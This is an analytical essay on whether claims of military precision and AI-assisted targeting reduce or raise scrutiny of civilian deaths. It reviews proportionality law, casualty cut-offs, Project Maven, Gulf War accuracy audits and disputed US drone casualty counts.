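According to Tripathi (2022), in *Book Review*, Zehfuss asks whether deaths that planners foresaw but did not intend can really be accidental. A court could not use all of her argument, because she is partly disputing the proportionality rule itself, which already allows for some foreseen deaths. Someone who accepts the rule can still agree with her that "accident" is a misleading word for a death that a planner included in an estimate.

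Michael Neu (2019), in a review also titled *War and the politics of ethics*, thinks she concedes too much. He objects that she concentrates on killing, when war also maims, displaces and starves people, and that she treats bombing and doing nothing as the only options. His second objection applies equally to official claims about precision, which encourage the public to compare one bomb with another and so make people less likely to ask about diplomacy or arms sales.

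### Keeping the figures secret

In April 2017 the Pentagon announced Project Maven, a programme to have software label objects in drone video. Google worked on it, but after employees protested, the company announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract. Officials disclosed that the software looked for 38 classes of object and was trained on 150,000 images labelled by hand. But Suchman reports that the Defense Department claimed all 5,000 documents about Google's work were exempt from freedom of information law.

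She asks how the programme would recognise what one press report called an "ISIS pickup truck". Software might find 95% of the pickup trucks in a video, and engineers could check that by counting. But that figure would not show how many of the trucks belonged to the Islamic State. Without the definitions, an outsider could not tell whether the engineers had tested the software on finding pickup trucks or on identifying Islamic State ones.

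In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Suchman writes that neither the United States nor its allies publish the details needed to assess software for predicting threats and choosing targets. She contrasts this with predictive policing, where the news organisation The Markup compared predictions with crime reports and found that fewer than 1% matched. The journalists could do this because they had both sets of data, but outsiders seldom have a list of the people an army's software recommended for attack, let alone reliable information about who they were.

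Armies have a legitimate reason for some of this secrecy, since an enemy that knew the 38 classes and their error rates could disguise its vehicles. That reason is weaker for withholding the results of strikes from years ago. In some cases the army may not have a reliable figure to withhold. Human Rights Watch argues that testers can only partially assess AI systems through formal methods and simulations.

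Secrecy is the best documented of the critics' concerns and depends least on guesses about psychology, because outsiders cannot test a claim without seeing the evidence behind it, whether or not they believe it. Armies kept targeting records secret long before they had smart bombs, so precision claims did not create the secrecy. But they may help governments maintain it, because officials can offer the public a reassuring description instead of the records.

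### What would count against the critics

Most of this work interprets documents and language. Zehfuss treats the idea of ethical war as a text to examine, and Tripathi notes that she does not investigate whether precision bombing has made war less ethical. Suchman compares official statements with casualty counts and earlier research, while Dorsey analyses law, doctrine and reported practice. These methods can show that a speech moved from one kind of accuracy to another, or that a procedure contains a numerical limit. Zehfuss, Suchman and Dorsey do not compare how closely people examined strikes before and after hearing a precision claim, so their conclusion about scrutiny remains a hypothesis.

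It is a hypothesis that researchers could test. Each part of it would be in trouble if they found the following.

| How scrutiny might fall | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| People mistake an accurate weapon for a well-chosen target | Journalists and legislators ask how officials chose targets just as often after the army adopts a more accurate weapon |
| A number replaces judgment | Given new information, officers who have seen a casualty estimate reach the same view as officers who have not |
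| Precautions drop out | The army delays, alters or cancels as large a share of strikes after it adopts targeting software as before |
| Officials dismiss deaths as accidents | Investigators pursue reported deaths from guided bombs as thoroughly as reported deaths from unguided ones |
| Secrecy prevents testing | Armies release more data about results when they advertise their accuracy |

Comparisons between countries could easily mislead. Many of the armies with the most guided weapons also answer to elected parliaments and a free press, which would increase scrutiny whatever officials said about precision. A better study would compare the same army before and after a change, or guided and unguided strikes in the same campaign.

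### How numbers expose mistakes

The obvious reply to the critics is that a numerical forecast can be checked against the outcome more easily than a vague one. If a commander writes that the risk to civilians is "low" and eleven people die, he can say that low risks sometimes materialise. If he writes that he expects two deaths, an investigator can compare the two figures. One bad result might still be chance. But if staff forecast 40 deaths over 100 strikes and investigators count 120, the method is probably flawed, and a commander who knows this can no longer claim that relying on it is reasonable.

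Dorsey accepts much of this. She wants armies to measure the same kinds of harm before and after each strike so that they can correct their forecasts. Her policy note, *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), concedes that AI tools can sometimes help prevent violations of the law. She objects to using numbers to end the discussion, and a defender of targeting software could share that objection.

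The critics also depend on recorded data. Suchman needed the Bureau's count to challenge Brennan. Researchers could reconstruct the Uruzgan strike in detail because the military had transcribed its radio and cockpit conversations, and the Los Angeles Times obtained a transcript through a freedom of information request. Recordings from the *Vincennes* had made a similar reconstruction possible for Iran Air Flight 655.

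In each of these cases, though, someone outside the chain of command had to collect the information or someone inside had to release it. The Loop's *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* argues that protecting civilians depends on institutions that make governments answer for civilian suffering, and that precision weapons serve a different purpose as those institutions weaken. If so, two countries could make the same claim about the same missile, and only the one with stronger institutions would find out whether it was true.

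## The case that precision claims raise the standard

Critics can also use a claim of precision against the army that makes it. If a general has said that his missiles can hit a single room, he can't easily blame the confusion of battle when one destroys the house next door. Some scholars therefore expect precision claims to make judgments of proportionality stricter. Political scientists have applied this argument to public opinion, and lawyers have applied it to the duty to take precautions.

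### What the public expects

Walsh (2015), in *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force*, argues that when people hear that an army uses precise weapons, they think more about civilian harm and care more about avoiding it. He adds that they also expect few civilian deaths, so they tolerate fewer. His two survey experiments fit this prediction.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people would accept ten civilian deaths in a raid with ordinary bombs, but only two after a minister has described the weapon as precise. If the raid kills four people, the minister's claim has made an otherwise acceptable result unacceptable. If it kills one, the result is acceptable under either standard. On this theory, a claim of precision hurts an army only when it is exaggerated, provided the public learns how many people died.

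Schmitt (2005), in *Precision attack and international humanitarian law*, noticed a similar shift among people who assess wars professionally. Some seemed close to assuming that any civilian death meant the attacker had failed to take precautions. He thought armies had encouraged this by telling audiences how discriminating their wars were. Viewers who had watched on CNN as a missile followed a city street found it hard to see dead civilians as the unavoidable result of a lawful attack.

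Schmitt considered whether the law should presume carelessness and require the attacker to prove otherwise, and concluded that the law did not go that far, which remains true. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, argues that a rocket attack that destroys civilian housing is not always indiscriminate, because an attacker's duties depend on the circumstances. A presumption would make a large practical difference, because the army, rather than the bereaved family, would have to find the evidence.

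### What investigators can infer from a crater

Even without a presumption, accurate weapons change the evidence. Schmitt puts the circular error probable of a Second World War B-17 bomber at about 3,300 feet. For the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a tail kit that steers an ordinary bomb by satellite, it is about 20 feet.

If misses follow a bell curve, only about 1 B-17 bomb in 400 would land within 200 feet of its aim point. An investigator could not infer carelessness from a crater 200 feet from a factory, because the crew had done unusually well. With the JDAM, fewer than 1 bomb in 500 would miss by more than 60 feet. A JDAM crater 200 feet from a barracks almost certainly means the guidance failed or someone aimed the bomb at something else, and the attacker has to explain which. Schmitt therefore thinks armies with guided weapons will find it harder to defend themselves against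 accusations of indiscriminate attack.

This reasoning requires the investigator to know the aim point, which outsiders seldom do. In Afghanistan, American aircraft twice bombed ICRC warehouses. Markham and Schmitt (2013), in *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict*, report that the weapons landed exactly where the crews had aimed them and that the targeting process had failed. Accurate weapons make it less plausible that a bomb went astray, but an army can still say that it misidentified the target. Schmitt expects people to become sceptical of that excuse too when the army has advanced surveillance, but outsiders would need to know what the analysts saw to test it.

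### Must an army use its guided weapons?

The legal argument depends mainly on the word "feasible" in Article 57. HPCR's *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009), adopted by consensus among a group of international experts, defines it as what is "practicable or practically possible" given the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. What is feasible therefore depends partly on the equipment an army has.

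Suppose two air forces plan to attack the same radio mast beside a block of flats. One has only unguided bombs and expects to kill eight civilians. The other also has guided bombs and expects to kill one if it uses them. The first may attack if the mast is valuable enough to justify eight deaths. The second breaks the law if it uses an unguided bomb without a good reason, even if eight deaths would not have been excessive. Schmitt says that armies therefore bear different burdens of care, and notes that the ICRC's commentary recognised this.

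Strictly, the burden comes from what an army can do, so a minister's false claim about a missile's precision does not oblige pilots to do the impossible. But a public claim is evidence of what the army could do, and a government that had made one would find it awkward to tell a court that no safer weapon was available.

After the 1991 Gulf War, lawyers began to ask whether countries had a general duty to use guided weapons. In a 1992 article whose title cited the weapons' "pinpoint accuracy" and asked whether countries were obliged to use them, Danielle Infeld argued that they were not. In 2000, after NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, Stuart Belt argued in the *Naval Law Review* that a customary rule now required guided weapons in urban areas.

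Schmitt found no basis for Belt's rule. He added that Belt had derived it from proportionality, although any such duty would have to come from the requirement to take precautions. The distinction matters because that requirement still applies when the expected deaths are not excessive.

Armies were using guided weapons more often. Schmitt reports that they accounted for 8.8% of attacks in the Gulf War, about a third of the munitions dropped over Kosovo, and 68% in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But customary law requires states to act out of a sense of legal obligation, and an air force may choose guided bombs simply because it needs fewer of them. Lucas (2003), in the US Air Force thesis *Precision Guided Munitions and Collateral Damage*, thought a customary rule unlikely to form. Custom develops slowly while weapons change constantly, and international law tends to prefer general principles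 to specific prohibitions where no treaty settles the matter.

There are also practical objections. A commander who uses his best weapons in the first week may have none left when the fighting reaches a city, so saving them can spare civilians. Schmitt and Widmar add that some guided bombs need soldiers on the ground to mark the target, which may put those soldiers in too much danger. Lucas lists bad conditions and enemy jamming as further obstacles. A rule about one kind of weapon could also distract commanders from less harmful methods, such as dropping carbon filaments on power lines to cut the power, or bombing a bridge at night when few people cross it.

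These objections are convincing, but the agreement among lawyers is less impressive than the number of publications makes it look. Schmitt wrote or co-wrote three of the works cited here and helped to draft HPCR's manual. He is a former US Air Force targeting officer, and Lucas was a serving Air Force major. Lawyers for the people being bombed might have given more weight to harm to civilians.

### The narrower duty

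HPCR's manual says there is no specific obligation to use guided weapons, but that in some situations an attacker cannot avoid indiscriminate attack, or minimise civilian harm, without them. For example, if a small military office stands in a crowded street and an unguided bomb would probably hit neighbouring homes, the attacker must use a guided weapon or find another way. If he can do neither, he may have to refrain from attacking the office.

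Schmitt argues that an army must use a more precise weapon, however expensive, if it is available, makes good military sense and will reduce civilian harm. Yet he also holds that states have no legal duty to buy such weapons, even if they could afford them and the weapons would save many lives. This creates an awkward incentive, because a government can limit its obligations by buying few guided bombs and then citing the shortage. A JDAM guidance kit cost about $20,000 in 2005, so that excuse was already hard to sympathise with, at least from a rich country.

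Accuracy also limits how an attacker may define a target. The law forbids treating several separate military targets in a town as one large target. Markham and Schmitt explain that an army able to hit each target separately must do so, while an army without that ability may attack the whole area, subject to the rules on proportionality and precautions.

Soldiers may have to accept some danger too. In *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War*, the US Department of Defense said that it had chosen aircraft and munitions to protect civilians as far as was "consistent with allowable risk to aircraft and aircrews". Schmitt thinks that the more civilian harm an attacker expects, the more risk it is reasonable to ask the attacker's forces to take.

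The dispute over how high NATO flew in Kosovo involved both bomb accuracy and target identification. Guided bombs are often more accurate when released from higher up, because they have longer to steer. But Human Rights Watch concluded that height had probably prevented a pilot from properly identifying his target when NATO bombed a column of Albanian refugees. An air force's claims about the accuracy of its bombs could therefore be true even if its pilots flew too high to tell refugees from soldiers.

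Markham and Schmitt expect the law to keep tightening. A bomb as inaccurate as those dropped by B-17s would now count as indiscriminate, and they think it plausible that lawyers will one day say the same of all air-dropped unguided bombs. They also expect people to become stricter about what counts as "excessive" harm.

A similar argument applies to the police. If a force advertises facial recognition software that wrongly flags 1 person in 6,000, it will struggle to justify a setting that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, because the rights test includes whether it could have used a less intrusive measure.

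### Reducing harm or denying it

High expectations can change what an army does. During the invasion of Iraq, American forces needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The law did not require this. Schmitt thinks the United States adopted the rule because it knew others would judge it harshly, given how capable its weapons were. That is plausible, though the government may also have wanted to avoid angering Iraqis it hoped to win over.

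But an army can also protect its reputation without killing fewer civilians. The damage to its reputation depends on how many civilians it kills, what share of the deaths become known, and how badly people react to each known death. A precision claim makes that reaction worse. Suppose an army kills 40 civilians and half the deaths become known. It can cut the number of known deaths from 20 to 10 by killing 20 fewer people or by halving the share of deaths that become known. Both benefit its reputation equally, and the second may be easier. The army could keep reporters away, withhold videos, or classify dead civilian men as fighters.

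Outsiders are badly placed to prevent this. In *Off target on the Iraq campaign*, a reply to Schmitt's criticism of Human Rights Watch's account of the Iraq war, the organisation's staff members PoKempner, Garlasco and Docherty (2003) complained that many of the interesting facts in this area of law are classified or unavailable outside the military. Brennan's statement that drones had caused no civilian deaths for almost a year is what one would expect from an official under pressure to meet a very high standard, although he may simply have believed it.

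### Armies that make no such claims

A government that claims its strikes are precise gives the public a standard to hold it to. A militia that fires unguided rockets into a town has made no such claim, so people are not surprised when it kills civilians. Journalists may therefore spend more time on one stray guided missile than on many unguided ones. The law is no more lenient toward the militia, because it requires every party to distinguish civilians from fighters and prohibits weapons that cannot be aimed at a military target.

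Schmitt worries about how weaker forces react to an enemy that can find and hit them easily. In Iraq in 2003, some fighters wore civilian clothes, used ambulances as scout vehicles and forced civilians to act as shields. He fears that a force with no hope of winning on the battlefield may attack civilians directly. These tactics respond to the weapons rather than to claims about their precision, but strict public expectations make human shields more useful because each civilian death does more political damage to the attacker.

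If unguided bombing became unlawful, poorer air forces would have to buy guided weapons, stop bombing or ignore the rule, though Markham and Schmitt think basic guided weapons are within reach of less advanced militaries.

The expectations may be hard to meet in a different kind of war. *Air Power, Accuracy, and the Law of Targeting* describes the wars in which air forces had used guided weapons extensively as "thoroughly unequal contests" against isolated and impoverished states. An attacker in that position can often wait for a better moment. If an equal opponent is jamming the attacker's bombs and destroying its aircraft every day, the attacker may have fewer feasible precautions, and a public used to the earlier wars may not understand why.

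### When scrutiny can rise and fall together

Claims of precision may make people less critical of a war before it starts but more critical of particular deaths once it is under way. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, share Cortright's concern that drones could make leaders more willing to fight, partly because the weapons are accurate. A voter could support a drone campaign because she expected few civilian deaths, and that expectation could make her angrier when a missile hit a wedding.

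People also have to recognise the dead as civilians before they can blame the army for their deaths. Someone who trusts the drone may assume that the people listed only as "other" in Suchman's figures for Pakistan were fighters, and so never apply the stricter standard. The same person might be outraged by the death of a child, who is obviously a civilian.

The two views therefore lead to different predictions for different cases. A precision claim should make judgments harsher when reporters can reach the site, identify the victims and establish who dropped the bomb. If they can't, the claim may be the public's only information about the strike.

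## The case that scale and casualty limits matter more than accuracy

Most arguments about precision concern a single strike: whether the missile will hit, whether the target is the right person, and whether anyone will check afterwards. But the number of civilians who die in a war also depends on how many strikes an army carries out and how many deaths it accepts in each. Some lawyers think these choices matter more than accuracy. They worry that using software to find targets quickly will make wars deadlier for civilians, even if the software makes no more mistakes than people do.

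### Why armies hold back

The laws of war permit soldiers to attack enemy fighters and military equipment but never require them to. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), the Israeli law scholars Shany and Shereshevsky illustrate this with a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell could lawfully have shot an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers, but he didn't feel like it.

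Pity is only one reason armies attack less than the law allows. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, adds practical and operational reasons, and points out that armies have often lacked the capacity to attack every lawful target. A commander might save bombs for a later battle, leave a bridge standing because his own troops will need it, or not know where most of the enemy's weapons are. Shereshevsky and Shany call this habit of holding back a "principle of restraint". It describes how armies have often behaved, and a court could not enforce it.

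Targeting software mainly affects how many targets an army can process. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a soldier can still decline to fire, as Orwell did, when a computer recommends a target. But an army short of analysts spares many targets without anyone deciding to be merciful. If software ends the shortage, the army will hold back only when somebody chooses to, and Shereshevsky thinks people are less likely to make that choice when the two sides hate each other.

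### Fifty targets a day

To show the change in scale, Shereshevsky imagines analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. He gives no figures for civilian deaths, so the ones here are invented. This example assumes that the army attacks every target, that each strike in the slow campaign is expected to kill two civilians, and that better weapons and information reduce this to 0.5 in the fast one.

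- Slow campaign: 100 strikes × 2 deaths = 200 deaths a year.
- Fast campaign: 50 strikes × 365 days × 0.5 deaths = about 9,100 deaths a year.

Each strike in the fast campaign is expected to kill a quarter as many civilians, but the campaign as a whole kills about 46 times as many. To keep the yearly total at 200, the army would have to reduce the expected harm to about one death in every 91 strikes. All 18,250 strikes might still be lawful, and a minister could truthfully announce that expected civilian deaths per strike had fallen by three quarters.

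The result doesn't depend on officers trusting the software blindly. If they rejected nine out of ten recommendations, they would still approve 1,825 strikes a year and expect about 900 deaths.

A defender of the fast campaign could reply that destroying 18,250 targets instead of 100 might end the war sooner. One month of the fast campaign would kill about 750 civilians, as many as the slow campaign would kill in just under four years. If the fast campaign won the war in a month and the slow one took a decade, the fast one would be much better for civilians.

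This is a serious argument, but it assumes that the extra targets matter. Analysts who can find only 100 targets a year will probably look for the important ones. A list of 18,250 is likely to include many ordinary fighters and storerooms, and destroying them may do little to shorten the war.

### Limits on expected deaths

Armies can also control harm with casualty cut-offs, above which a strike needs higher approval.

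American forces began using such limits after they failed to kill Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001, the episode that Deptula blamed on restrictive rules. Peter Gersten, a retired colonel who headed the drone operations cell, told Defense Daily that a military lawyer had stopped the strike because the four people around Omar might be civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. A few months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance, so that a commander with a limit of six who saw four people could fire without an argument. By this account, officers wanted limits partly to make strikes easier to approve, which complicates Dorsey's view that armies designed them to send difficult decisions to senior officers.

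The president and the head of Central Command gave guidance on how many deaths to tolerate, which varied with the target. Gersten recalled a limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden and usually zero for a low-level commander. Officers who expected to exceed the limit had to ask someone more senior, in some cases the defence secretary or the president. Approval may not have been hard to get. During the campaign against the Islamic State, Gersten sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15. He said Austin told him every time to do what he thought best.

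These limits are policy, and governments can change them without changing the law. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) linked a higher American tolerance for civilian deaths to a new strategy that included recapturing the Iraqi city of Ramadi and killing or capturing more Islamic State leaders. The proportionality rule did not change. Because it weighs civilian harm against the target's value, a strike below the cut-off can be unlawful if the target is worth very little, and a strike on a very valuable target can be lawful above it. Deptula told Defense Daily that a limit of zero goes far beyond what international law requires.

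An army therefore doesn't necessarily break the law by loosening its casualty limits. The law professor Geoffrey Corn was among those who objected that a New York Times analysis of Israel's more permissive rules in Gaza had misunderstood what proportionality requires. The change could still have led to many deaths.

A hypothetical list of 1,000 targets shows how casualty limits and accuracy interact. With an older weapon, strikes on 600 of the targets would kill no civilians, strikes on 300 would kill three each, and strikes on the last 100, in crowded buildings, would kill 15 each. A newer weapon halves the deaths from every strike. The army attacks every target within its casualty limit and allows no exceptions.

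| Limit on expected deaths | Older weapon | Newer weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 strikes, no deaths | 600 strikes, no deaths |
| 5 | 900 strikes, 900 deaths | 900 strikes, 450 deaths |
| 10 | 900 strikes, 900 deaths | 1,000 strikes, 1,200 deaths |
| 20 | 1,000 strikes, 2,400 deaths | 1,000 strikes, 1,200 deaths |

If the army raises its limit from 5 expected deaths to 20, the newer weapon will kill more people than the older one did before the change. If the limit stays at 10, the newer weapon still increases the number of deaths, because it reduces the expected deaths in the crowded buildings from 15 to 7.5 and the army attacks them for the first time.

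There is some support for the idea that casualty limits matter in practice. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, a British organisation that investigates civilian harm, told Defense Daily that there was strong evidence that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians. But part of the difference may be due to where the fighting took place. American forces accepted more civilian deaths when they turned to retaking cities, and fighting in cities would have endangered more civilians under any limit.

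Cut-offs also depend on a good forecast of civilian deaths. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting in 2003, told Defense Daily that his team had estimated the number of people at risk in Iraq from old census figures. In March 2017 an American guided bomb killed two snipers in a building in Mosul and set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted there. More than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know they were inside, so even the lowest limit would not have stopped him. The Pentagon dropped cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018, saying it had not found them effective or useful.

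### Why the total does not count

The proportionality rule applies to one attack at a time, so deaths from earlier strikes are not weighed in judging the next one. In the fast campaign, the last strike of the year is subject to the same test as the first, although about 9,100 people have died in between. An officer could apply the rule correctly 18,250 times without needing to know how many people had died in total.

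Earlier damage counts when it makes the next attack more harmful. If three pumping stations supply a town and an army has already destroyed two, destroying the third will leave everyone without water, so the commander must expect more harm from that attack than from the first. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* includes indirect and cumulative harm in what armies must anticipate when they apply the rules on proportionality and precautions. This clearly covers the third pumping station, but it is much harder to apply to 18,250 strikes on unrelated houses, because one family's death doesn't make the next strike more dangerous to another family across the city.

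The law of self-defence does look at a state's use of force more broadly. According to the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, a state that can effectively neutralise an armed attack by less destructive means must use them, in addition to following the rules on individual attacks. But this is a test for governments deciding how to respond to an attack, and an officer approving dozens of strikes a day would not normally apply it. Some lawyers have proposed weighing the total harm against the war's strategic aims as the fighting continues, but they present this as a change to the law.

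### Stricter rules for software

Shereshevsky and Shany suggest making proportionality stricter when software helps choose the target. Courts could presume that a strike is illegal if the expected harm exceeds a fixed number, and the army would then have to justify the strike. Or the law could allow software-assisted strikes only against high-value targets.

A fixed threshold for expected deaths per strike would do little about the problem that worries them most. If the threshold were one death, all 18,250 strikes in the fast campaign would pass, because each is expected to cause 0.5 deaths, while the 100 strikes in the slow campaign would fail. Such a threshold can prevent very deadly attacks, but it can't limit the total deaths from many small ones.

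Restricting the software to high-value targets would reduce the number of strikes. If 1 target in 50 qualified, the fast campaign would shrink to 365 strikes and about 180 deaths a year, slightly fewer than the slow one. Shereshevsky acknowledges the difficulty of deciding what counts as high value. An army that wanted to keep up its pace could classify more of its enemies that way.

Both proposals could also encourage fighters to hide among civilians. If an enemy knows that a strike becomes presumptively illegal above five expected deaths, it has a reason to keep six civilians near every rocket launcher. Shereshevsky says the reform would succeed only if it didn't encourage this. Deptula makes a similar point about existing law, arguing that if armies could never attack when they expected civilian deaths, fighters could surround themselves with civilians and be safe.

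But attackers may have other options. When Iraqi forces put anti-aircraft missiles beside mosques, Deptula had his aircraft drop 500-pound bombs filled with concrete, which could wreck a launcher without exploding. A strict limit on civilian deaths can give an army more reason to look for methods like this than a permissive one would.

If a rule applied only to software-assisted strikes, two armies could attack identical houses and expect the same number of deaths, but only the one that had used software would face the presumption. Armies would then have a reason to hide the software's role, and outsiders would struggle to prove it. Engineers could instead build restraint into the software, for example by leaving minor targets off its lists. Shany and Shereshevsky consider a similar idea for autonomous weapons, but see few signs that states plan to develop them.

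### Would armies have struck as widely anyway?

Shereshevsky says that his argument about restraint is theoretical and that nobody yet knows whether armies without such systems would have caused much less destruction. A government determined to bomb widely might have done so with human analysts, as far as the number of analysts allowed. He and Shany list other possible causes of the death toll in Gaza, including anger and a desire for revenge, loose interpretations of the law, and fighters based among civilians in a crowded territory.

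McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026), in *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, examined six conflicts for the Norwegian Refugee Council, a humanitarian organisation. They found that armies were carrying out more strikes, faster and with less rigorous checks, and that AI systems were producing targets more quickly than people could validate them. These findings fit Shereshevsky's account, but McAvoy and her colleagues attribute much of the harm to other causes. Drones, which are cheap and available to more than 100 states and dozens of armed groups, are now the largest cause of civilian deaths in several conflicts. In many cases the attackers deliberately targeted civilians, and neither accurate weapons nor a shorter target list would protect people from such attacks.

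Researchers could learn more by finding out what limited the number of strikes before an army adopted the software. If aircraft often stayed on the ground because analysts had run out of targets, a faster supply of targets probably led to more strikes. If the army was already using all its bombs and crews, the software might have changed which buildings it hit, but could not have greatly increased the number of strikes.

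## Claimed precision and counted deaths from guided bombs and drones

All these arguments depend on how often precise attacks go wrong. American officials made strong claims about this between 1991 and 2021, and auditors, journalists and sometimes the officials themselves later checked those claims.

### Counting hits in the Gulf War

During the 1991 Gulf War, television viewers watched laser-guided bombs fly down ventilation shafts. The Defense Department later told Congress that the F-117, a stealth aircraft, had hit its targets with 1,634 of its 2,040 bombs, or 80%. Texas Instruments, which made the most advanced guidance system for laser-guided bombs, advertised "one target, one bomb".

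The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government programmes for Congress, compared such claims with the war's records and interviewed more than 100 pilots and planners. It published most of its findings in *Operation Desert Storm* (1997). The F-117 unit's database listed 1,677 hits, and the auditors questioned almost a third of them.

| Entries in the F-117 database | Number |
|---|---|
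| Reported hits | 1,677 |
| Hits with a recorded distance between the bomb and its aim point | 360 |
| Hits with no video | 96 |
| Hits with faulty video, or video that did not record the impact | 69 |
| Hits with remarks that contradicted them | 49 |
| Hits with at least one of these problems | 535 |

Some of these doubts are minor, since half of the 360 bombs with a recorded distance landed within about 5 metres of the aim point, which would usually be close enough to destroy the target. But one bomb counted as a hit landed 164.5 metres away, and another struck the wrong bunker. In peacetime training, the unit had treated a miss of more than three feet as a gross error and counted any bomb without video as a miss. In wartime, it counted a hit whenever its officers judged that the bomb had probably hurt the enemy.

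GAO estimated that the true hit rate was between 55% and 80%. That rate covers only the bombs that pilots dropped, and on a quarter of planned strikes they dropped none, mostly because of bad weather. The chance that a planned strike would hit its target was therefore between 41% (0.75 × 0.55) and 60% (0.75 × 0.80). A commander deciding how many aircraft to send would need these lower figures, but the hit rate for dropped bombs would matter more to someone living next to the target.

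The unit's officers justified accepting pilots' word without video by saying the F-117 had shown superior accuracy in the war. Analysts were much stricter with other aircraft, and credited A-10 pilots with only one destroyed tank for every three they claimed. This is unusually direct evidence for the critics' view that a reputation for precision reduces scrutiny. The officers' reasoning was also circular, because the unchecked hits raised the accuracy figure used to justify not checking them.

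GAO also examined 20 targets that pilots had attacked with the Texas Instruments system, dropping two to ten bombs on each and four on average. The Pentagon replied that bridges and hardened shelters usually need more than one bomb even after a direct hit, and GAO agreed. Military intelligence analysts had also found that at one airfield, at least seven bombs hit a single bunker, although the third and fourth had already done enough damage. Planners had sent aircraft back because they did not have, or did not understand, the information about the earlier strikes. Extra bombs were therefore not always a sign of inaccuracy, but they did mean more explosions than the slogan implied.

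Some figures were misleading because of what they measured. The Defense Department's 98% success rate for Tomahawk cruise missiles counted successful launches. The Los Angeles Times article *Gulf War's Workhorse Weapons Lose Accuracy Points in Analysis* cited people with access to classified data who said the missiles had hit their intended targets slightly more than half the time. The Navy said a missile could succeed without striking its target.

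Pentagon officials conceded that the 80% figure was exaggerated, but argued that hitting the target with two bombs in five was still an enormous improvement on earlier wars. The Air Force Association's Air & Space Forces Magazine was more hostile and published a rebuttal, *GAO Launches a Dud*. GAO itself called the F-117's hit rate highly effective. It counted hits, not civilian deaths, so its review doesn't show how dangerous the bombing was to Iraqis. It did find that pilots flying high to avoid anti-aircraft fire sometimes couldn't tell a tank from a truck, an error that a bomb's guidance would not correct.

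### "A single collateral death"

Twenty years later, the disputed claims were about deaths. On 29 June 2011, Brennan said there "hasn't been a single collateral death" from US counterterrorism operations in nearly a year, and he credited the precision of American capabilities.

For *US claims of 'no civilian deaths' are untrue* (2011), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism examined 116 reported CIA drone strikes in Pakistan over the previous ten months. It identified 45 to 56 civilians, including six children, killed in ten of the strikes, and thought another 15 needed investigation. The White House and Brennan's office declined to comment. A senior official, speaking anonymously, called the list "wildly inaccurate" but would not share any evidence.

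The deadliest of these strikes hit the town of Datta Khel on 17 March 2011 and killed an estimated 42 people. Woods (2013), writing for the Bureau, reports that tribal elders and local policemen had gathered there to settle a mining dispute, and that a small number of Taliban were also present. An anonymous American official said the dead were heavily armed men who had behaved like militants. Pakistan's government summoned the American ambassador the next day, three months before Brennan spoke, and he passed its complaint to senior officials in Washington.

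Brennan later told ABC News that he had meant the government had "no information about a single civilian" being killed. This much weaker claim was also wrong about the government as a whole. Woods and Serle (2013) describe leaked intelligence records, obtained by the news agency McClatchy, that listed a civilian death on 22 April 2011, though Brennan may not have seen that record. The leaked files apparently did not list the civilian deaths at Datta Khel.

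The counting method may explain the omission. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the government in effect counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence later proved him innocent, and all the civilians who died at Datta Khel were adult men. An official told ProPublica that counting men this way was "not wrong" when a group of them was in a house where the government knew people were making explosives or planning an attack.

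In its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reported 473 strikes between 2009 and 2015 outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. It estimated that they killed 64 to 116 non-combatants, while estimates by outside organisations ranged from just over 200 to just over 900. ODNI denied that officials treated all men of military age near a target as combatants, and said it counted people as non-combatants when there was too little evidence to decide.

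By 2013 the Bureau had raised its count of civilians killed in Pakistan in the ten months before Brennan's speech to 76. If that is right, the death toll for those ten months was higher than the lowest official figure for seven years of strikes in several countries.

The two sides' counts were closer for 2016, when the Obama administration reported 53 strikes and one non-combatant death and the Bureau counted 49 strikes and four to six civilian deaths (Purkiss, 2017). By then the government required "near certainty" that no civilian would die, but researchers disagree about the rule's effect. *Double Standards* (2021) reviews work by scholars who drew opposite conclusions about it from the same casualty data.

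### How the United States forecasts harm

Officials also had confidence in their procedures. Before a planned strike, American staff follow a collateral damage estimation method that the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out. Gregory McNeal, a law professor who interviewed people involved and collected released documents, explained how it works in practice in *Guest Post*, an article for the website Lawfare. In outline:

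1. **Identify the target.** Commanders need reasonable certainty that the person or object is a lawful target. Staff must tell them about any assumptions and doubts, and if identification fails, the strike doesn't go ahead.
2. **Check the no-strike list.** The most sensitive places include hospitals, schools, embassies and mosques. A second category includes homes, markets and power stations.
3. **Map the danger.** Analysts use test data on each weapon's blast and fragments, together with information about the terrain, the building and the direction of attack, to draw a hazard area.
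4. **Look for civilians and protected buildings inside it.**
5. **Reduce the harm.** Staff may choose a smaller bomb, set it to explode underground, or aim at the corner of the building furthest from the neighbours.
6. **Estimate the casualties** if people are still in danger.
7. **Send the decision to the right person.** In Afghanistan around 2010, a forecast of even one civilian casualty went to the defence secretary, compared with 30 in Iraq.

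The sixth step uses tables of how many people usually occupy different kinds of building. If a blast would affect 500 square metres of housing, the tables give eight people per 1,000 square metres at night, and half of those affected would probably be killed or wounded, staff would forecast two casualties (0.5 × 8 × 0.5). They can calculate the blast fairly well, but the number of people is only an average for that kind of building.

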